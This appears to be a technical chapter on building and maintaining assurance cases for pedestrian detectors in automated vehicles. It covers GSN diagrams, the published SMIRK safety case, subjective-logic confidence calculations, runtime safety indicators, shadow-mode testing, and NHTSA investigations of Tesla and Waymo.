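An assurance case, also called a safety case, connects the evidence about a detector to the claim that the car is safe enough, in steps that an assessor can check one at a time. By the time the detector is ready for release, its developers have test reports, retraining results and measurements of the monitors, none of which is enough on its own to establish that claim.

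### Goal structuring notation

Engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), a type of diagram with a separate symbol for each part. A goal is a claim that needs support. A strategy describes how the team breaks a goal into smaller ones. A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. An assumption is a condition that the team accepts without proving in the argument. Arrows connect each goal to its support and assumptions.

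A small argument about the bicycle couriers from the earlier example might read as follows:

- Goal: The detector finds cyclists with large boxes on their backs as reliably as other cyclists.
- Strategy: Compare the miss rates of the two groups at equal distances.
- Solution: A report on a test with 400 couriers and 400 other cyclists.
- Assumption: The couriers in the test resemble those in the ODD.

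If couriers in a new city carry boxes twice as large, the report is still correct but no longer supports the goal. An assessor who sees the assumption in the diagram knows to check it.

GSN has no formal rule for whether a goal needs all its sub-goals or only one of them, or for how to treat conflicting evidence (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*). Teams also sometimes draw GSN diagrams to document decisions they have already made (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

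### Four kinds of evidence for one claim

The claim in the earlier worked example was that the perception stack misses at most one pedestrian in five million encounters. Suppose a team tests the complete stack in 30,000 representative encounters and finds no misses. By the zero-failure formula, this supports an upper bound of one miss in 10,000 encounters, which is 500 times the claimed limit. The assurance case therefore needs other kinds of evidence to make it credible that the miss rate is much lower than this test can show.

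| Evidence | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rate | No misses in 30,000 encounters | A direct measurement of the complete stack |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Miss rates for couriers, for children and in fog | Where misses cluster, including in rare conditions |
| Design-time measures | Miss rate for couriers before and after retraining | Whether the team understood a cause well enough to reduce it |
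| Operation-time measures | Share of camera misses that a lidar comparison catches in time | What happens to the errors that remain |

The couriers show why the direct test is not enough. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a courier, the 30,000 encounters include about 30 of them. A stack that misses 2% of couriers would have a 55% chance of passing without a single miss, although its courier misses alone would exceed the limit a hundredfold. A separate test with 400 couriers would reveal about eight misses. But that test cannot show how common couriers are, or whether there are other groups nobody has thought to test.

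Burton arranges the measures in a scheme similar to a bow-tie diagram, with design-time measures on the side showing an insufficiency's causes and operation-time measures on the side showing its consequences. Engineers can also trace a failure found in testing back to its cause, then check which measure should have prevented it.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Few complete safety cases for perception are public. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that reacts to pedestrians, along with its source code and data. SMIRK runs only in the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. It is a level 1 driver-assistance function, so a human drives and SMIRK only brakes. The developers followed AMLAS, a University of York process that divides the assurance of a machine-learning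 component into six stages and requires 34 documents and other items.

The radar first detects an object. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. When it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules removes impossible results, such as pedestrians in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and always at full force.

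The ODD is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so most of the requirements apply to pedestrians within 80 metres.

SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call "ghost braking", the driver can do almost nothing. They therefore designed the monitor to prevent braking when the object looks unfamiliar. With the same design in a driverless car, nobody would be there to brake for a pedestrian whom the monitor had wrongly rejected.

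All the images come from the simulator. The developers ran eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance, and five geometric shapes through 20 scenarios each. They used each figure in only one dataset so that near-identical images would not appear in different datasets. The detector was trained on three adults in casual or business clothes. The final test used three other figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not taken part in the training ran this test on 208,884 images.

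| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% (written requirement) or 3% (results) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

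The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the 50-centimetre limit. The slowest image in the system tests took 51.6 milliseconds to process, fast enough for the required ten images per second.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its monitor meets every requirement, but for the five-frame windows this is true only under the looser limit in their results table. The written requirement allows 1% of windows, and the measured share is 2.3%.

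The percentages in the first two rows include images without any pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3% in the first row. The detector alone was therefore almost perfect on these data.

A larger gap in the argument is that the developers did not derive the limits from an acceptable number of collisions. They took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, adapted most of the other limits from earlier research, and checked that SMIRK worked well with these values. Meeting the limits therefore does not show that the risk is low enough.

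### The monitor and the construction worker

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image differs from the training data. The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the final test, and without it the detector would have exceeded the limit on false positives. But it also rejected real people, and misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres.

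The results by subgroup show who these people were. The table covers all distances.

| Group | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone partly outside the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 (92%) involved the construction worker, probably because the autoencoder was trained only on people in casual and business clothes. Road workers are part of the specified ODD, so the monitor was rejecting people the car was supposed to protect. The published discussion of the subgroups concentrates on children, whose misses occurred mostly beyond 80 metres. Within 80 metres, the detector and monitor together missed only 0.6% of children.

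The 3.8% figure could understate the effect on an encounter, because SMIRK treats an object that the monitor has rejected once as unfamiliar from then on, whatever later images show. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking altogether. The car braked in all eight simulated drives with a construction worker, but even if those drives were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

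The people partly outside the image were entering or leaving the camera's view. Without the monitor, the detector missed 165 of them. It also missed 165 people within 50 metres, and these are probably the same cases. The requirements set no separate limit for this group, and its high miss rate does not show in the averages.

For the system tests, the developers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios that together covered every pair of conditions, such as a child and a high speed. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all of them, but two ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and hardly slowed before hitting the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and braking reduced the speed from 40 to 11 km/h. Both count as passed because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent.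 The car also braked in 25 variants with slightly changed values, and it never braked for a geometric shape.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would apply to a real vehicle. The simulated landscape contains little that could be mistaken for a pedestrian, so the detector had few chances to produce false positives. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. The monitor is unreliable at close range, so the developers disabled it for objects within 10 metres.

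### Why the results cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying results from different tests can count the same safeguard twice. The direct test of 30,000 encounters used the complete stack, including the lidar comparison, and supports a miss rate below one in 10,000. If another test shows that the lidar comparison catches 98% of camera misses in time, multiplying one in 10,000 by the remaining 2% gives one in 500,000. This result is invalid because the first figure already includes the benefit of the lidar comparison.

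Multiplying the two results could still be wrong even if the first test covered only the camera. As with redundant channels, the lidar may fail in the same fog that caused the camera misses. The two tests may also share data. If the annotators overlooked people in dark clothes, the team underestimates the detector's misses and has no record of whether the monitor caught them, so both results look better than they should.

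Some evidence cannot be expressed as a rate and multiplied with other rates. For example, the SMIRK developers formally reviewed the requirements and the data specification once they had a first working version. Such a review can reveal that a group of pedestrians was left out, but it does not give the probability that the detector will recognize the next pedestrian.

One measure can also weaken the evidence for another. SMIRK's monitor solved the false-positive problem but increased misses fourteenfold. Retraining the detector has a less visible effect, because it changes the activations that some monitors use as input. A team that retrains its detector to find more couriers has to test the monitor again, because the old result applies only to the monitor combined with the previous detector.

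### Confidence arguments and counter-evidence

A goal and its test report may both be sound even though the report does not support the goal. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues address this by marking "assurance claim points" in the assurance case diagram. At each point, the team must argue separately why an assessor should trust the step. The points cover the assumptions, the requirements, the training process, the training data, the test data and the performance results.

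Four questions about the test data and the results are examined for two methods. The methods are an ordinary test set and an exhaustive search around selected images for small image disturbances that change the network's output.

| Question | Ordinary test set | Search around selected images |
|---|---|---|
| Can the method reveal the relevant faults? | Not all systematic weaknesses, and few cases of brittleness | Yes, for the disturbances defined beforehand |
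| Does the result relate to performance in traffic? | Yes, if the recording conditions match | Unclear |
| Are the samples representative? | They probably share the biases of the training data | Depends on the chosen images |
| Does the result extend to other inputs? | Only as far as the size and distribution of the set allow | Unclear |

Burton and colleagues then looked for counter-evidence, meaning results that reduce confidence in a test. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes with labelled pedestrians, and searched its inner layers for feature maps that responded to people's lower bodies. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records where a learned pattern appears in an image. When they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich, the ten maps they report were active for the lower body in 5% to 25% of cases, down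 from 80% to 85%.

Counting only total misses and false positives for partly hidden pedestrians may not show that a detector depends on seeing legs. Suppose 90% of these pedestrians have visible legs, and the detector misses 2% of that group and 30% of those whose legs are hidden. Its overall miss rate is 4.8%, so it would pass a limit of 5%.

However, the experiment does not show that this network misses people with hidden legs. Maps that respond to legs will probably respond less when the legs are covered, and in the published example the network still detected a woman whose lower half was masked. The finding gives the team a reason to doubt its test set, but the team has to measure the miss rate separately for each hidden part of the body to learn whether there is a dangerous weakness.

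### Confidence as a calculation

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence to place in an argument. Herd and colleagues use the subjective opinions described earlier, which split a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Their opinions concern whether a claim in the argument is true, rather than how often a detector finds people, as in CUBICS. The method builds on 2024 work that expressed safety contracts in subjective logic and on a 2025 extension for recorded reasons for doubt.

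Each goal, assumption and piece of evidence receives an opinion, and each type of connection has its own calculation:

- When a goal needs all its sub-goals, the calculation is a form of multiplication.
- When any one sub-goal is enough, it is the corresponding "or" operation.
- When independent evidence supports the same claim, the calculation adds the evidence together, which reduces the uncertainty.

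The step from support to goal also has an opinion, because the support may be true without justifying the goal.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. A team tests a detector in 18 cities, and it meets its recall targets in all of them. With 18 results in favour, none against and the usual prior weight of 2, the opinion that the detector meets its targets throughout the ODD is

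belief = 18 / (18 + 0 + 2) = 0.90

uncertainty = 2 / (18 + 0 + 2) = 0.10

The team also needs an opinion on whether a detector that meets these targets will keep its safety contract in traffic. Eight earlier versions met the targets, and all eight kept the contract, so the belief is 8/10 = 0.80 and the uncertainty 0.20. The team cautiously assumes that a detector below its targets would break the contract. Under this assumption, the two beliefs multiply:

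belief that the detector keeps its contract = 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

A belief of 0.72 measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the detector meets its contract, and the remaining 0.28 is uncertainty. It does not mean that the detector finds 72% of pedestrians.

Suppose a second group analyses the same 18 cities with different software and again finds that the detector meets its targets. If the team treats this as independent evidence, it has 36 results in favour, and the belief in the targets rises to 36/38 = 0.95 and the belief in the contract to 0.76. But both groups used the same recordings, so most of the increase is unjustified. For dependent evidence, subjective logic has a different operation that averages the two opinions and leaves the belief in the targets at 0.90. The team has to recognise the dependence to choose the right operation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge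 that arguments often violate the independence assumption, for example when several measures use the same dataset or model, and leave a systematic treatment to future work.

Testing in even a thousand cities could not raise the belief in the contract above 0.80, because only eight earlier versions support the step from meeting the targets to meeting the contract. To raise it further, the team needs better evidence that its targets predict performance in traffic.

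Assumptions work in a similar way. If the belief that the lens stays clean is 0.90, and the contract would fail otherwise, the overall belief falls from 0.72 to 0.65. Applying the same assumption again at a higher goal would wrongly reduce the overall belief to 0.58. The method prevents this by marking each assumption after the calculation has used it.

In the paper's example, which has three pieces of evidence, the belief in the top goal is 0.86 even when the evidence is beyond doubt, because each step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. These values are illustrative. Adding one more intermediate goal with the same values would lower the belief to about 0.82 without any change to the vehicle. Two teams could therefore get different results for the same detector because one drew a more detailed diagram.

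### Doubts, bias and Assurance 2.0

These confidence values can look more exact than the judgements behind them. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners worried mainly about the extra effort and the lack of guidance on producing and interpreting them. The calculation is more useful for comparisons within one argument, such as finding the step that limits the result, than for deciding whether a value such as 0.86 is enough to release a car.

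An engineer whose job is to show that a detector is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias affects arguments with and without numbers. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, addresses it with defeaters, which Chen and colleagues describe as challenges that the team must either answer or openly accept as remaining risks. For SMIRK, a defeater might be that the monitor's training data included no one in work clothes, so the monitor may reject people dressed that way. The developers could have answered it by testing the monitor separately on construction workers or by adding them to the training data.

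The framework also limits each step in the argument to one of five types, such as breaking a claim into parts or replacing an abstract claim with a more specific one. Side claims justify each step. This makes it harder to hide a weak inference between two well-written goals.

Another part of Assurance 2.0 draws on confirmation theory, in which evidence supports a claim more strongly if that evidence would be unlikely were the claim false. SMIRK braked in all 50 pedestrian scenarios. A system that misses one pedestrian in five million encounters would almost certainly do the same, but a system that misses one in 1,000 would still have a 95% chance of doing so. The result therefore barely helps to distinguish between the two, although it rules out a system that fails often.

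Independent reviewers can also counter bias. In the formal reviews of the SMIRK documents, each reviewer first worked alone, and the team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. If one reviewer finds 12 problems, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same problems. Redundant sensors have the same difficulty. All the reviewers came from organisations in the project, and the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits still appeared in the published paper.

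An argument can also be too vague for any result to contradict it. For example, a team can defend the claim "The detector is robust in relevant conditions" by declaring any condition in which the detector fails irrelevant. Recording a defeater helps only if the team also states beforehand which result would confirm it. For the monitor, that result could be a miss rate above 1% for any group of pedestrians in the ODD, in which case the construction worker would have counted as a failure.

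The stated aim of Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible confidence", a state in which no credible new information would overturn the safety judgement. Engineers can aim for this with a brake controller whose behaviour they can specify completely, but they cannot show that they have reached it for a pedestrian detector on public roads, where new vehicles, clothes and habits keep appearing. Chen and colleagues also list confirmation bias, measuring confidence and handling defeaters in practice among the framework's unsolved problems.

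They propose a more systematic search for missing arguments. They divide development into three stages (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment) and examine each under six headings borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This can reveal that nobody has considered, for example, how annotators are trained. But a team can fill in every heading and still not think of the construction worker.

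### Is a convincing case possible?

The proposal to combine four kinds of evidence depends on the claim that developers can build a convincing assurance case if they allow for the model's insufficiencies in the vehicle's design and can determine the remaining failures with enough confidence.

SMIRK shows that developers can meet part of the first condition. Its developers recorded that the monitor was unreliable at close range, changed the design accordingly, and relied on the driver as a fallback. But a team can allow only for insufficiencies it has noticed. Although the published results showed the weakness with the construction worker, the design made no allowance for it.

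The second condition is much harder to meet. The SMIRK developers measured misses per image and tested 50 simulated encounters with pedestrians, but they did not estimate how often the system would fail to protect someone on a real road. For a driver-assistance function with a narrow ODD, an assessor might accept a weaker estimate because the driver is still watching. For a driverless car, no one has yet shown that a convincing case is possible. The worked example still has a gap of a factor of 500 between the direct test and the limit, and no published method turns the other evidence into a reliable number that closes it.

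Developers can narrow the gap by restricting the function, which Burton expects to be necessary in many applications. If a lower speed limit reduces the probability that a miss kills someone from 10% to 1%, the permitted miss rate rises tenfold, to one in 500,000 encounters. The same test of 30,000 encounters then leaves a gap of a factor of 50 instead of 500, and testing the whole claim directly would take 1.5 million encounters instead of 15 million.

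## Keeping the argument valid after release

An assessor approves a perception stack for the model, sensors and traffic that the tests covered. All of these change while the cars are in service, so an argument that was sound at release can later become invalid.

### Assumptions that can expire

The operational profile can change within weeks. In the earlier example of two cities, the software caused 0.74 failures per million encounters in city A, where 2% of encounters took place in rain at night. If a wet autumn raises that share to 5% and lowers the daytime share by three percentage points, the same software causes 1.33 failures per million and exceeds the limit of one.

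Sensors age, and workshops replace them. If a repair leaves the camera pointing half a degree to one side, the stack misplaces a pedestrian 60 metres away by about half a metre, which exceeds the 0.3 metres allowed by the safety contract.

Other road users adapt to the cars. Once people learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step out in front of them. If these encounters became five times as frequent, the permitted miss rate would fall from one in five million to one in 25 million. The model also changes whenever the developer sends new weights to the fleet.

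UL 4600 offers safety performance indicators (SPIs) as a way to notice such changes. Each SPI attaches a measurable value and a threshold to a claim in the assurance case, and a value beyond the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. For camera alignment, the value could be the average sideways offset between camera and lidar detections. SPIs can be lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as crashes, or leading indicators, which count warning signs.

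### Confidence updates during operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses leading indicators to update confidence in a claim while the car drives. Its inputs are the subjective opinion the team formed about the claim during development and the indicator's results over a short window of frames.

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at construction sites, which they ran in the CARLA simulator. In earlier tests, it had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. During the simulated drive, a monitor

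1. compares the detected cones with those actually present, for each of ten frames
2. records a violation for every frame in which the detector misses at least half of the cones
3. turns the ten results into an opinion on whether the indicator holds
4. uses this opinion to update the claim.

The update rule is

new opinion = ¬SPI ⊠ (claim ⊕ SPI)

The operation ⊕ adds the new evidence to the old, as in the earlier calculations. Then ⊠ moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. The table shows the effect on a claim with 18 results in its favour, assuming that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief in the indicator.

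| Situation | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Ten frames, no violations | 0.933 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Ten frames, three violations, without the penalty | 0.833 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Ten frames, three violations, with the penalty | 0.625 | 0.308 | 0.067 |

Herd and Heinemann want this asymmetry because a violation may call for prompt action, while a window without one is only weak evidence. In the simulation, belief dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another. It then recovered slowly. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short drive at night. The experiment shows how the rule behaves but doesn't test whether lower belief predicts more failures.

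The penalty makes the result useful as an alarm but not as a probability. Under the table's assumption, if the cone detector violates the threshold in one frame of every ten-frame window, belief falls from 0.96 to below 0.2 within 20 windows, even though the other nine frames pass.

The indicator can also miss a real decline. A detector that overlooks four of ten cones in every frame never reaches the threshold, so confidence in the claim about its recall rises even though its true recall is 60%. Frames without cones also count as successes, so an hour on a road without construction sites would add 36,000 of them at ten frames per second.

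Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds need extensive tuning and that the method treats successive windows as independent. The method also gets the cones' true positions from the simulator. On the road, the monitor would need a substitute, such as a comparison with lidar, which cannot reveal a cone that both sensors miss.

### What shadow mode can show

In shadow mode, a new model processes live sensor data in a car that the old model or a human driver controls. The car stores the new model's outputs but does not act on them. Developers can compare the old and new models on the same encounters without putting anyone at risk from the new one.

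Nobody has labelled these encounters, so when the models disagree about whether a pedestrian is present, the team knows only that one is wrong. If the models disagree in 300 of a million encounters, their miss rates differ by at most 300 per million, but either model could be better.

Annotators now check the 300 recordings. Of these, 200 show a person whom only the old model missed, 60 show a person whom only the new model missed, and 40 show no person. The new model therefore misses 140 fewer people. The team can calculate this difference without labelling the other encounters, because people whom both models found or both missed do not affect it.

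Shadow mode can show that a model has improved, but not that it is good enough, because it does not reveal the misses both models share. The new model's total miss rate therefore remains unknown. If the models share no misses, the new one misses 60 people per million and meets the earlier limit of one in 2,200 (about 455 per million) for a single redundant channel. If they share 500 misses per million, it misses 560 and exceeds that limit.

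Later frames can supply some of the missing labels. If the car detects a person at 20 metres, software can trace her back through the recording and find that the new model missed her at 60 metres. This does not work for people whom neither model ever detects. The recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the car had driven differently, such as whether the car behind would have stopped in time if the new model had braked two seconds earlier.

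### Evidence after retraining

For every change to a deployed system, Chen and colleagues list an impact assessment, regression tests (repeated tests that reveal what has become worse), renewed verification and validation, and an update of the safety case. For a retrained detector with the same sensors and ODD, this could mean the following:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety contract | Keep |
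| Labelled test recordings | Keep, unless the team used the old model's failures on them to choose training data |
| Recall in each condition | Measure again |
| Monitors that use the network's activations | Recalibrate and test again |
| Joint misses of camera and lidar | Measure again |
| Distance driven in service | Credit in part |

These tests are still necessary when the new model has a better average. Suppose the old model missed 100 people in 100,000 encounters and the new one misses 80, including 50 whom the old one found. If 40 of those 50 are among the 1,000 wheelchair users in the test, the new model misses at least 4% of wheelchair users. Comparing the two models person by person reveals this weakness, which the improved total conceals.

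The credit for the old record depends on how often the models behave differently:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + δ × q

Here δ is the share of encounters in which the old and new models' outputs differ, and q is the share of those encounters in which the new model fails. The formula holds because when the outputs agree, the new model can fail only if the old one did.

Suppose the team splits the limit of one miss in five million equally between the two terms, so δ × q may be at most one in ten million. If the models disagree in one encounter in 1,000, the new model may fail in at most one disagreement in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula, the team needs 30,000 disagreements without a failure, which it would collect in 30 million encounters.

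Annotators have to label only a thousandth of these encounters, but the fleet has to drive twice as far as in a direct test. With one encounter every 50 kilometres, the fleet would have to drive 1.5 billion kilometres, which would take Waymo's fleet four to five years at its spring 2026 pace. The team also needs good evidence for the old failure rate, which road testing rarely provides.

### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

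Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only with cameras. A monitor, which Tesla calls the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. In October 2024, the American road safety agency NHTSA began investigating whether the monitor misses such impairment or warns drivers too late.

NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 and moved the case to an engineering analysis. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

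Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labels that prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so the agency believes the count may be too low.

The agency describes its conclusions as concerns and has not determined that the cars have a safety defect. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way in October 2026.

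In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks questions much like those an assessor would ask about a monitor. The agency wants the numbers of correct and false alarms, the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust, and comparisons between software versions. It also asks why a 2024 update changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change can reduce the share of errors that drivers catch in time, even if the monitor flags as many errors as before.

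An earlier NHTSA investigation concerned false alarms in Teslas. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that complaints about unexpected slowing increased when Tesla replaced a combination of radar and cameras with cameras alone in 2021. They also increased after a recall for phantom braking drew attention to the problem, so the sensor change may not explain the whole increase. Incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, and NHTSA closed the case after software updates, citing the decline and the low hazard.

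### Waymo's recalls and the errors that returned

A software update can introduce an error, as in Waymo's recall over cars passing stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says the problem began with the software release of 20 August 2025 and ended with the release of 5 November. It also says that no collisions occurred and that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional. The error may therefore lie in how the software interpreted the bus's signals or decided to respond, and the filing does not establish that the car failed to detect the bus.

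Waymo finished updating all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after that. The November release may not have removed the error, or a later release may have introduced a similar error. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 to find the cause and judge the remedy, but has not yet reached a conclusion.

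Problems also continued after a Waymo recall over closed freeways. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of NHTSA's recall entry, Waymo began an update on 16 June 2026 that was meant to detect freeway construction zones and keep cars out of them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that a later filing lists eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Some of these closures may have differed from those the June update covered.

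California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips throughout the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall covers all 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo was still working on the software remedy when it filed. Removing freeways from the ODD protects people in the meantime. Waymo took a similar step after a car drove into a flooded road in April, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

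The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The car would have passed a perception test that checks only whether it detected the officer and understood the signal. The contract also needs to state how long an instruction remains valid when its source is out of sight.

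Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents or the original school-bus incidents, so its crash statistics could not have revealed either problem. A leading indicator, such as the number of closed lanes entered per million kilometres, could have, provided the closures were identified by something other than the driving software.

### Models trained from sensor data to trajectory

Most of the evidence discussed so far assumes a separate perception output, such as an object list, which an end-to-end model may not have. Chen and colleagues apply their safety-case framework to Wayve's AV2.0 system, in which a single neural network performs all driving tasks.

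One argument for this design is that an object list discards useful information. If a detector gives a half-hidden child a score of 0.3, the software deletes her box and the planner doesn't slow down for her. An end-to-end network can use the weak evidence and slow down. Developers also train it for the driving task itself, so they don't have to decide in advance which objects and properties the planner will need.

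Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, support part of this argument. They consider fixed "if this, then that" rules inadequate for the variety of real traffic. For example, the free space outside a school at the end of lessons resembles the free lane beside a motorway traffic jam, but outside the school, children may step out from between the vehicles. To choose a suitable speed, the car has to combine perception with an understanding of the situation and a prediction of what people will do.

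They also write that fixed interfaces let engineers check and update one module without validating the whole system again, as long as the module meets its specification. Developers lose this advantage with a single network that does everything, because it has no separate modules to validate, and its decisions are also harder to interpret. Modular stacks are losing some of the advantage too, because prediction and planning increasingly influence each other and perception.

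Many of the earlier methods still apply to an end-to-end model, but in a different form:

| Purpose | With an object list | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Pedestrian on the list within 1.5 seconds | Car starts braking early enough to stop before the pedestrian |
| Metric | Recall and miss rate | Collisions, braking needed and closest distance |
| ODD monitor | Applies | Applies |
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Uses the image or activations | Uses the image or activations |
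| Uncertainty | Disagreement about objects | Disagreement about trajectories |
| Plausibility check | Compares objects across sensors and frames | Needs objects from a separate channel |

Behavioural tests need more driving than detector tests. If a car passes 100 people for every one who requires a reaction, a recording provides 100 trials of the detector but only one of the car's response. In simulation, a team can run the same scene with and without a pedestrian and compare the trajectories. If the trajectories are identical when the car should have slowed down, the model has failed, but the test does not show whether it missed the pedestrian or misjudged the danger.

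Some end-to-end networks also output a list of detected objects, which engineers can test in the usual way. But a correct detection does not prove that the planned trajectory depends on it. The network could detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through her, so engineers have to test both outputs together.

There is little published safety evidence for AV2.0 models. Applied in full, the framework of Chen and colleagues produces at least 150 sub-arguments, and the paper works out three groups of these for AV2.0. The three groups cover requirements documents, the qualifications of test staff, and methods for monitoring and updating the cars. They help a team organise its work but include no measurements of driving performance.

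### An independent check on the trajectory

Ullrich and colleagues argue that to use AI safely without a human in the loop, developers must ensure either that no errors occur or that a monitor detects them and prevents serious consequences. For an end-to-end model, the second option leads to a hybrid design. The network proposes a trajectory, and a separate channel, for example with lidar and radar, checks the planned path for solid objects. If the car could not stop in time, the channel applies the brakes.

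This channel has an easier task than a complete perception stack because it does not need to distinguish a cyclist from a mattress. Engineers can give it a conventional contract with limits on distance, position error and false alarms. The car must still slow down where people may be hidden, as it must with any perception channel.

Suppose the network fails to react to one pedestrian in 100,000. To meet the limit of one in five million, the checking channel may let through at most 2% of these failures. As with the monitors described earlier, confirming this takes about 150 network failures, and the channel must catch all of them in time.

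After retraining the network, the developers can keep the evidence about how well the unchanged checking channel detects obstacles, but not the 2% figure. The new network may fail in different situations, such as fog, where the checking channel is also weak, so the developers have to collect new failures and measure again how many the checking channel catches.
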